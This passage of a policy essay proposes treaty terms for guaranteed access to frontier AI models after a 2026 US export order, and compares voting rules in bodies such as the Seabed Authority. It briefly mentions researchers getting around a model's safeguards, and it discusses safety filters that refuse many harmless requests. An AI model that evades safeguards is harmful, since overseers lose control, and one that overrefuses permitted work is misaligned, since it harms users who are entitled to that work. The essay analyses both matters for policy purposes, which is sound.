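The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said its own tests showed that weaker models, including one from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could find the same software flaws, a conclusion it had an obvious interest in reaching. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior US official instead blamed the way the company had responded to problems with the release. Outsiders could not easily judge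 between these accounts because the government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out.

Access returned in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained Mythos 5 first. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, while still discussing foreign partners' access to Mythos 5 with the US government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

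Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks Europeans overreacted. He describes the order as a hasty response with the only tool available, and argues that Washington has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies than shutting off its most profitable companies. This is plausible, but losing service harms a clinic just as much when nobody intended the harm.

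Reiners also argues that the United States should guarantee access, because buyers who doubt its reliability will turn to other suppliers. The EU's senior digital official mainly sought such a guarantee when he went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration, but he did not get one. Stanciuc (2026) reported in July, in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, that Washington was deciding which NATO allies could use the models most capable of hacking. If allies have to wait for access, Sierra Leone can expect to wait longer. Buying from China would only partly solve this problem, since the US and Chinese governments are both tightening control over the release of frontier models, according to Li (2026) in *AI's new gatekeepers*.

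### Safeguards and the power to suspend

The treaty has to set the conditions for normal use. If it allows "such safeguards as the supplier considers necessary", suppliers can respond quickly to new kinds of attack, but they can also keep adding conditions, as the nuclear suppliers did after most states had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first sign of this would be paperwork that suppliers don't require from similar customers at home. A closed list, such as "only the safeguards in Annex B", is fairer but goes out of date. If suppliers ask for exceptions every month, members need to update the list more often.

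Suspension is more contentious. Frontier states will ask for the right to suspend access "whenever they consider their security at risk". They are unlikely to sign without some version of this right, but that wording would let them use access as leverage in an unrelated quarrel. Suspensions that come without stated reasons or soon after a diplomatic dispute should alarm holders.

Holders of the guarantee might prefer a clause saying that "only the members may suspend access, after a hearing". But a hearing would take weeks, and GPT-6.2 Astra required a response within hours. Under such a clause, suppliers would probably switch functions off anyway and call it maintenance, so a rise in unexplained outages would be a sign of this.

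A more workable rule is that "a supplier may withhold a named function or block a named user at once, but must justify this within 14 days". Only the function or user that caused the concern would lose access, so a nurse could keep asking the AI questions while the supplier investigated a hacking risk. A supplier could still abuse the rule by issuing a new suspension every two weeks, so the treaty should treat repeated suspensions for the same reason as a single suspension.

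### Four ways to reduce the conflict

Tiered access gives most people a restricted model and vetted users a stronger one. Anthropic's Project Glasswing works this way. About 50 organisations received Mythos Preview in April 2026 to look for flaws in their software, and they found more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic is adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which must meet security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*). A treaty could let every state with an access guarantee nominate its incident response team and its central bank, and the supplier would judge them against published criteria. Many low-income countries have no incident response team, so the treaty would also have to require the supplier to help train one.

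The stronger tier should run on the provider's servers. If the provider removes a dangerous ability from a model and then hands over the weights, the ability may come back. AISI found in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked but might not withstand further training by users.

Monitored use relies on filters that check requests and block suspicious ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to stop some harmless requests too, and the change it made after the June order increased the number. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter stops 99% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 malicious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of its refusals would be mistakes. A rich company can call the developer to complain, but a ministry in Malawi needs a right to have its complaints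 answered. It also needs some assurance that the logs of its security work won't reach a foreign intelligence service.

An independent panel could review refusals. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale for the severity of techniques that bypass safeguards. Its first criterion, how far a technique takes a user beyond widely available tools, would suit a panel well. If Anthropic's account of June is right, a panel using this test would probably have advised lifting the order within days. But frontier states are unlikely to let foreigners overrule them on national security, and they may refuse to show the panel secret evidence.

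Compensation offers a way round that objection. The supplier state still decides whether to withhold a function, and the panel decides only whether the state must pay for doing so. Having to pay also gives the supplier a reason to withhold no more than necessary. A rich state might find it affordable to cut off a small one, so the rate should rise each month.

For cyber defence, help would be better than money. The supplier could run the withheld model on the holder's networks, with permission, and report the flaws it finds. If AISI's median of $168 a run is typical, testing 100 networks in each of 100 countries once a year would cost about $1.7 million in model use, plus a larger sum for staff. Some holders would refuse to trust a foreign government with a list of their weaknesses, and they should be able to take the money instead.

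These measures work best together. Tiers and filters address most of the suppliers' fears, while review and compensation make a cut-off more costly and easier to challenge. None of them would stop a supplier that decided to break the treaty, so a holder would still need its local fallback.

### How the promise reaches private developers

A treaty binds governments, but companies own the models. The mildest wording, "supplier states shall encourage their developers to provide access", would be easy to sign but also to ignore. Such a clause has failed if no developer has offered access by the end of the first year.

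A stronger version requires supplier states to "ensure by law that their developers provide access". It would cover every developer, but companies would fight it, as seabed mining companies fought compulsory technology transfer, and the US Congress might never pass the law. Members would know within a year or so whether a supplier state was following through, because they could see whether anyone had introduced a bill.

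The more realistic course is to have a fund "buy access from developers under standard contracts", while supplier states promise not to block those contracts except under the suspension rules. Developers would have much less reason to object because they would be paid. The governments' promise matters because, as the June order showed, a developer can't honour a contract if its own government forbids it to. The arrangement fails if the fund runs short of money or developers decline to renew, so members should watch for contracts that all expire in the same year.

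The contracts also need a rule for shortages. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that the US administration objected to a wider list of Mythos users partly on the grounds that Anthropic lacked the compute. That may well have been true, but the holder of an access guarantee can't easily check such a claim. The contracts should therefore bar a developer that is short of capacity from cutting guaranteed access by a larger proportion than it cuts access for its other customers.

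### When members revise the terms

The ozone fund's three-year cycle gives recipients a stable budget, but a clause such as "members shall review this article every three years" would be too slow for the technical terms of an AI agreement. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow about 200-fold in three years, and newer models have exceeded the trend. The review interval is too long if suppliers and holders are both ignoring the written terms by the second year.

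Annual review would reduce the growth between meetings to about sixfold. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal to review treaty limits on training compute yearly and another to revise them as often as every couple of months. But frequent talks favour governments with large delegations and give suppliers repeated chances to weaken the terms. Poorer holders missing the meetings would be the sign of this.

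Members could instead revise the terms whenever testers report a major change, such as an open-weight model overtaking the guaranteed service. This ties revisions to events, but someone must decide what counts as major, and disputes over each report would be a problem. A sensible combination is a yearly review of the technical annexes, an extra review when testers report a major change, and a rule that the old terms continue until members agree on new ones.

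### A model clause

Washington would find paragraphs 6 and 8 the hardest to accept, given its response to the EU. If it refused them, a duty to give reasons and a ban on cut-offs by nationality would still improve on the situation in June 2026.

1. From the first 1 January after this treaty enters into force, each supplier state shall ensure that every holder can use the service in paragraph 2. If a supplier state does not answer a request for further access within 60 days, the request succeeds.
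2. The service is the newest model that developers in the supplier state sell to the public, in the quantity that Annex A sets. It shall not score below the best open-weight model on the tests in Annex A.
3. A supplier state may improve the service without consent. It may reduce the service only with the holder's written agreement. If the holder does not reply within 60 days, the secretariat shall decide on its behalf.
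4. Holders may pool their access, or lend it to one another for up to a year. They may not sell it to anyone else. The secretariat shall buy back unused access at the price in Annex A.
5. A supplier state may require only the safeguards in Annex B. It shall give users that a holder nominates, and that meet the criteria in Annex B, access to functions it withholds from the public.
6. A supplier state may withhold a function or block a user at once, on evidence of a serious risk of harm, but shall not exclude people on grounds of nationality alone. It shall give its reasons to the review panel within 14 days. If the panel finds them insufficient, the supplier state shall restore access or pay the holder at the monthly rate in Annex A, which rises with time.
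7. While it withholds a function useful for defending networks, a supplier state shall offer to do that work for the holder free of charge. It shall restore the function once testers find the same ability in an open-weight model.
8. Each supplier state shall ensure that its laws, including its export controls, let developers perform their contracts under this article, except as paragraph 6 allows. The contracts shall bind every company in a developer's group. In a shortage, a developer shall not cut guaranteed access by a larger proportion than other customers' access.
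9. Members shall review the annexes every year, and whenever testers report a major change. Existing terms continue until members agree on new ones.

### A checklist for judging a draft

| Question | Answer that should worry a latecomer state | Answer that should worry a supplier state |
|---|---|---|
| When does the service start if nobody does anything? | Never | Before anyone has checked the users |
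| Could the supplier comply in year five with a model that is free to download? | Yes | No, and it must also share models it sells to nobody |
| What happens if a ministry answers no letters for a year? | It loses access | The supplier can't change anything |
| Who can end up using the access? | Only the ministry, even if most of it goes unused | Anyone who pays the ministry |
| Can a supplier add safeguards alone? | Yes, at any time | No, even during an attack |
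| How quickly can a supplier withhold a dangerous function? | At once, without giving reasons | Only after a hearing |
| What does a wrongful cut-off cost? | Nothing | A sum with no upper limit |
| Can a government order stop a developer from performing its contract? | Yes, for any reason | No, for no reason at all |
| What applies if a review ends without agreement? | Nothing, because the terms lapse | Last year's safeguards, with no way to respond to a new threat |

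## Deciding who votes

The value of an access guarantee whose annexes change every year depends on its holders' influence over the changes. If suppliers alone could revise the list of safeguards, they could make the guarantee worthless without breaking the treaty. Latecomer states that ask for a say in the rules are therefore also protecting whatever else they obtain.

Wolfrum (1995) argues in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex* that a body's voting system should suit the kind of decisions it makes. The UN General Assembly can give every state an equal vote because it mostly issues recommendations. A body that makes binding rules needs the cooperation of the states most affected. Without that cooperation, a vote achieves little, as with the Assembly's 1969 moratorium on seabed mining.

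### Four existing models

| Body | How members decide | Who can block a decision | If only the United States objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU conferences | One vote per state, simple majority | Half of those voting | The rule passes, but the US can enter a reservation against it |
| IAEA Board | 35 members with one vote each; simple majority, or two thirds for the budget | 18 members, or 12 on the budget | The decision passes |
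| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Votes weighted by financial quota; majority of votes, or 85% for the largest decisions | Holders of more than 15% of votes on the largest decisions | The largest decisions fail |
| Seabed Authority's Council | 36 members with one vote each; usually two thirds | 13 members, a majority of any chamber, or any one member on a few subjects | Most decisions pass, but those that need consensus fail |

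Latecomers may still have to bargain under equal voting, the rule that seems to favor them most because they have the numbers. Developing states already had a majority at the ITU in 1985, but they had to bargain for their satellite plan because it would have been useless if satellite owners ignored it.

The IAEA reserves some seats on its Board of Governors for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. The outgoing Board designates these states each year, 13 in practice, and the full membership elects the other 22 members. The leading nuclear powers always return, so their seats are effectively permanent, but they have no veto. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with Russia and China voting against. To enforce such a finding, the Board can only refer the case to the UN Security Council, where both countries have vetoes.

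At the IMF, which lends to governments in financial trouble, the United States has about 16.5% of the votes and Sierra Leone about 0.07%. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have about 14%, slightly less than they need to block the largest decisions. Weighted votes suit a fund because they reward members for paying in, but they are a poor fit for safety rules because a state's exposure to a cyberattack doesn't depend on its contribution.

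### How the Seabed Authority's Council votes

The Authority combines equal votes with protection for states with particular interests at stake. The 1994 Agreement divides the Council's 36 seats among five groups, which form four voting chambers.

| Group | Seats | Who qualifies | Votes needed to block as a chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 4 | States with more than 2% of world consumption or imports of the minerals | 3 |
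| Investors | 4 | Chosen from the eight states with the largest investments in seabed mining | 3 |
| Exporters | 4 | Major exporters from mines on land, including at least two developing states that depend on them | 3 |
| Special interests | 6 | Developing states, such as landlocked, island, populous or very poor ones | About 11, together with the developing states in the regional group |
| Regional balance | 18 | States from every region, chosen to make the whole Council geographically fair | See above; other states in this group have no chamber |

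Members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a substantive decision needs the support of two thirds of the members voting, or 24 if all 36 vote. It also fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it, so three of the four consumer states can block a decision that the other 33 members support.

Once the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission has recommended a mining plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of every chamber. Two of the four investor states can therefore prevent a rejection that the other 34 members want. If the Council does not decide within 60 days, the plan normally counts as approved.

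Voting by chamber doesn't apply to revenue sharing, the subject that matters most to latecomers. As Wolfrum explains, the Council must adopt revenue-sharing rules by consensus, so any single member can block them. The Council must also work from the recommendations of a Finance Committee that decides by consensus. The five largest contributors have guaranteed seats on that committee until the Authority can fund itself.

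### What changed in 1994, and why both sides agreed

The 1982 text gave the Council almost the same 36 seats but no chambers. According to the United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4. The Authority*, the Council would have decided some matters by two thirds and others, including the budget and control over mining, by three quarters. Thirteen votes would have blocked a decision under the two-thirds rule, and 10 under the three-quarters rule.

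Wolfrum expected Western states to hold 8 to 10 seats, Eastern Europe 3 or 4, and developing states 22 to 25. With those numbers, the West could barely block a decision that needed a three-quarters majority, and could not alone block one that needed two-thirds. Developing states might have had enough votes to reach two-thirds by themselves.

The chambers reduced the number of allies an industrial state needed to block a decision from nine or twelve to two. The United States also gained a lasting claim to a seat that the 1982 text had reserved for the largest consumer of the minerals. In return, the industrial states gave up the three-quarters requirement, which made decisions that no chamber opposes easier to pass.

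Developing states had long objected to special places for small groups of countries. But they had already accepted parity between groups at the International Fund for Agricultural Development, which divided 1,800 votes equally among Western donors, oil exporters and other developing countries. In the last months of the seabed talks, delegates were still arguing over whether groups made up mainly of developing states should count as chambers, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*. Developing states won that point, which reduced the votes they needed to block a decision only from 13 to about 11 but gave them the same kind of protection as the miners. They also wanted the industrial states to join and pay.

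The United States never took its seat, and in recent years China, Italy, Japan and Russia have held the four consumer places. A rule meant largely to reassure the United States has therefore given China and Russia two of the three votes needed to block a decision. Drafters who include chambers in an AI agreement should expect the chambers' membership to change too.

### An AI council with three chambers

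In a hypothetical council of 30 members, the United States and China would hold the two seats in the frontier chamber. Ten seats would go to states that supply chips, chipmaking equipment or large data centres, such as the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, and the other 18 to latecomer states. A state that qualified for two chambers would have to choose one, as states must at the Authority.

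Decisions need a two-thirds majority, or 20 votes if everyone votes. Without chambers, the 18 latecomers and two suppliers could set a training cap for the United States and China even if both objected.

The exact wording of the chamber rule matters a great deal because the frontier chamber is so small. The Authority's ordinary decisions pass unless a majority in any chamber opposes them, but rejecting a mining plan requires a majority in every chamber. In a chamber of two, a split vote would block a rejection but not an ordinary decision.

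| Who wants to block | Seats | Votes needed if no chamber may oppose | Votes needed if every chamber must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier states | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Suppliers | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Latecomers | 18 | 10 | 9 |
| Any members together | 30 | 11 | 11 |

The chamber reduces the number of votes latecomers need to block a decision by only one or two, because any 11 members can already block one. Its membership matters more. If Finland and Singapore count as latecomers, the treaty should reserve at least ten of the chamber's 18 seats for low- and lower-middle-income states, so that they can block a decision without richer countries' help.

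Latecomers' votes would also become valuable to others, as American aid to temporary members of the Security Council suggests. A frontier state that wanted to weaken a sharing rule would need to win over nine of the 18. Rotating the seats would reduce the incentive to buy votes, since a payment would then buy only a few years of support.

### Voting on training limits

Suppose the council votes to lower the cap on training, and only the United States objects. If no chamber can block the rule, it passes by 29 votes to 1. But a cap that either the United States or China rejects would achieve very little. Lowering the cap therefore needs the approval of every chamber, which gives each of the two countries a veto.

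The same wording lets nine latecomers block a limit that both frontier states want. They might do so to demand more money or because they share Argentina's dislike of regulation. The damage would be limited, since the United States and China could still restrain their own developers by a separate agreement. The latecomers would mainly be stopping the limit from applying to themselves, which is fair for them to control.

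Nine latecomers could also stop the council from raising the cap. This is the best use of their votes, because their people are exposed to the risks and, unlike the frontier states, they have no other way to prevent an increase.

The council needs a faster rule for emergencies. It could borrow the Authority's reversed burden, so that a technical body's order to suspend a training run takes effect unless 20 members, including a majority of every chamber, reject it. But China's vote alone could then keep an American run suspended, and vice versa. The order should therefore expire after 60 days unless the council renews it under the ordinary rule for limits, which restores each state's veto.

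### Voting on sharing

A 1% levy on developers' revenue would fall mostly on American companies. If it could pass as long as no chamber opposed it, China could support it, and the council would adopt it over an American objection. The United States would then refuse to collect the money. The United States would insist on the stricter wording, or on consensus as at the Authority.

The frontier states will almost certainly be able to block any increase in what they pay. Latecomers can get the equivalent power to block reductions, but it is useful only if payments have already been set. At the Authority, governments left the sharing formula to a later vote that any Council member can block, and they still have no formula. An AI treaty should therefore set the first rate and formula in its own text and keep them in force until every chamber approves a change.

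Deciding which projects get the money is a separate matter, and contributors need less control over it. The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental work in developing countries, gives recipients 18 of the 32 seats on its Council. If its members can't reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60% of participating states and of states that provide 60% of contributions. If an AI fund used that rule and set contributions by the UN's scale, the United States would contribute about 22% and China about 20%, so they could block a grant only by voting together.

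### Whether vetoes would paralyse the council

The International Seabed Authority has still not finished its mining regulations, but this delay is weak evidence against vetoes. The regulations need consensus, so the chambers did not cause the delay. Governments also disagree about whether mining should happen at all, and no voting rule would resolve that. Decisions can be slow without a veto, too. The ITU, which gives every state one vote, took 23 years to fix its rule on silence.

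When a council fails to decide, a default rule applies, and that rule favours someone. The Authority's drafters chose a default that protects miners. If the Council misses its two-year deadline for regulations, it must still consider a pending application to mine. An AI treaty should set each default separately so that a deadlock does not deprive any side of what it was promised. Existing sharing payments should continue, existing limits on training should remain, and emergency suspensions should lapse.

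Vetoes still have a serious drawback. If dangerous models became much cheaper to train and the United States refused to lower the cap, the other 29 members could do nothing about it within the council. They could still bar the developers concerned from their markets, and the treaty should say that a veto does not prevent this.

### Whether seats without expertise are symbolic

A minister who can't judge a test report may vote with an ally or a donor. The experience with the satellite plans supports this objection. Many states lost protection because nobody in the ministry read the circulars. Zambia has complained that developing countries lack the money to take part properly in the UN's AI talks.

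However, many votes don't require engineering knowledge. A finance ministry in Malawi can judge a levy as well as one in Germany can. Small states can also use procedural rights effectively, as Nauru did when it triggered the two-year deadline for the mining regulations. But Nauru's move suited the mining company it sponsored, which suggests that a state without its own experts may rely on advisers who have their own interests.

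The latecomer chamber should therefore have a technical staff that answers only to its members. Ten engineers at $250,000 each would cost $2.5 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the $3 billion that Guterres wants for the UN's AI fund. They could explain a proposed threshold in plain terms and rerun the tests behind it. The council should pay them from its regular budget, because a frontier state could withdraw a voluntary contribution after a vote it disliked.

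### Votes in existing and proposed AI bodies

No existing AI body has had to use its votes to restrain a frontier state. The World AI Cooperation Organization comes closest to equal voting. China has one vote in its Council, like every other member, and no veto. This poses little risk to China while the organisation sets no limits on Chinese companies.

When the organisation was founded, Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN's own arrangements give states seats but few votes. The Global Dialogue ends with a summary by its chairs, and the 40 members of the scientific panel serve as individuals, with no more than two from any country. Guterres has asked for independent oversight of his proposed risk framework but has not settled who would appoint the overseers.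 By contrast, amendments to the Council of Europe's AI convention need every party's acceptance.

Researchers' proposals are often vague about voting, even when they would transfer a great deal of power. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single international facility with a monopoly on advanced AI. They promise open membership, an equitable division of the benefits, and a chance for states outside the race to "meaningfully influence the direction of AI development", but accept that security may require keeping most members out of the most sensitive research. They don't say how members would vote, so a government would have to give up its right to develop advanced AI before knowing whether it could influence what the facility built.

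The role of companies is also undecided. Developers signed the Paris Declaration alongside governments, and they know more about their models than any ministry does. There is a precedent for private votes in a treaty body. In the International Labour Organization, each country has two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, and each delegate has a vote. But if the frontier chamber admitted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alongside the United States and China, American companies would hold three of its five seats.
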